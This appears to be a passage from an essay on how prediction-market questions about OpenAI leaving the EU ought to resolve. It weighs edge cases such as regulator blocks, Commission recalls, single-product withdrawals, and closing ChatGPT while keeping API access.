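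The Sora delay is also poor evidence that the AI Act was driving OpenAI away, because the UK, where the Act does not apply, waited just as long. Data protection law may be a bigger factor, as research reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) suggests. The payment feature of Dots works only in the United States, and GPT-6 Astra had no EU data zone in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*. These are smaller gaps, and OpenAI still did business with the European customers who lacked these features.

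A regulator's block is harder to classify. A temporary block in one country, like Italy's in 2023, is not an exit from the EU, though it would have been enough for YES on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question. In another Manifold question, on whether the EU will take action against a Chinese AI company, a binding order to withdraw a system counts as enforcement, as do investigations and fines.

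If the Commission recalled all of OpenAI's models across the EU, a question about ChatGPT's availability should resolve as unavailable. The answer to whether OpenAI would "leave" would depend on how the company responded. YES would be fairer if OpenAI gave up on the market instead of fixing the fault, since that is close to what Altman described, and NO would be fairer if it fixed the fault and came back within weeks.

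Withdrawing one model or product while others stay on sale should not count either. Manifold has a separate question for that kind of event, *Will any OpenAI models be restricted to US in 2026?*, which has traded at 24%. It would resolve YES if OpenAI kept just one model for American users, even if Europeans could still use all the others.

The hardest case would be OpenAI closing ChatGPT in the EU but continuing to sell API access to its models. Most Europeans would say OpenAI had left, but European companies that build software on its models would disagree, and they would be right on a literal reading of "cease operating". A question's creator would have to settle this in the criteria, preferably before anyone bet.
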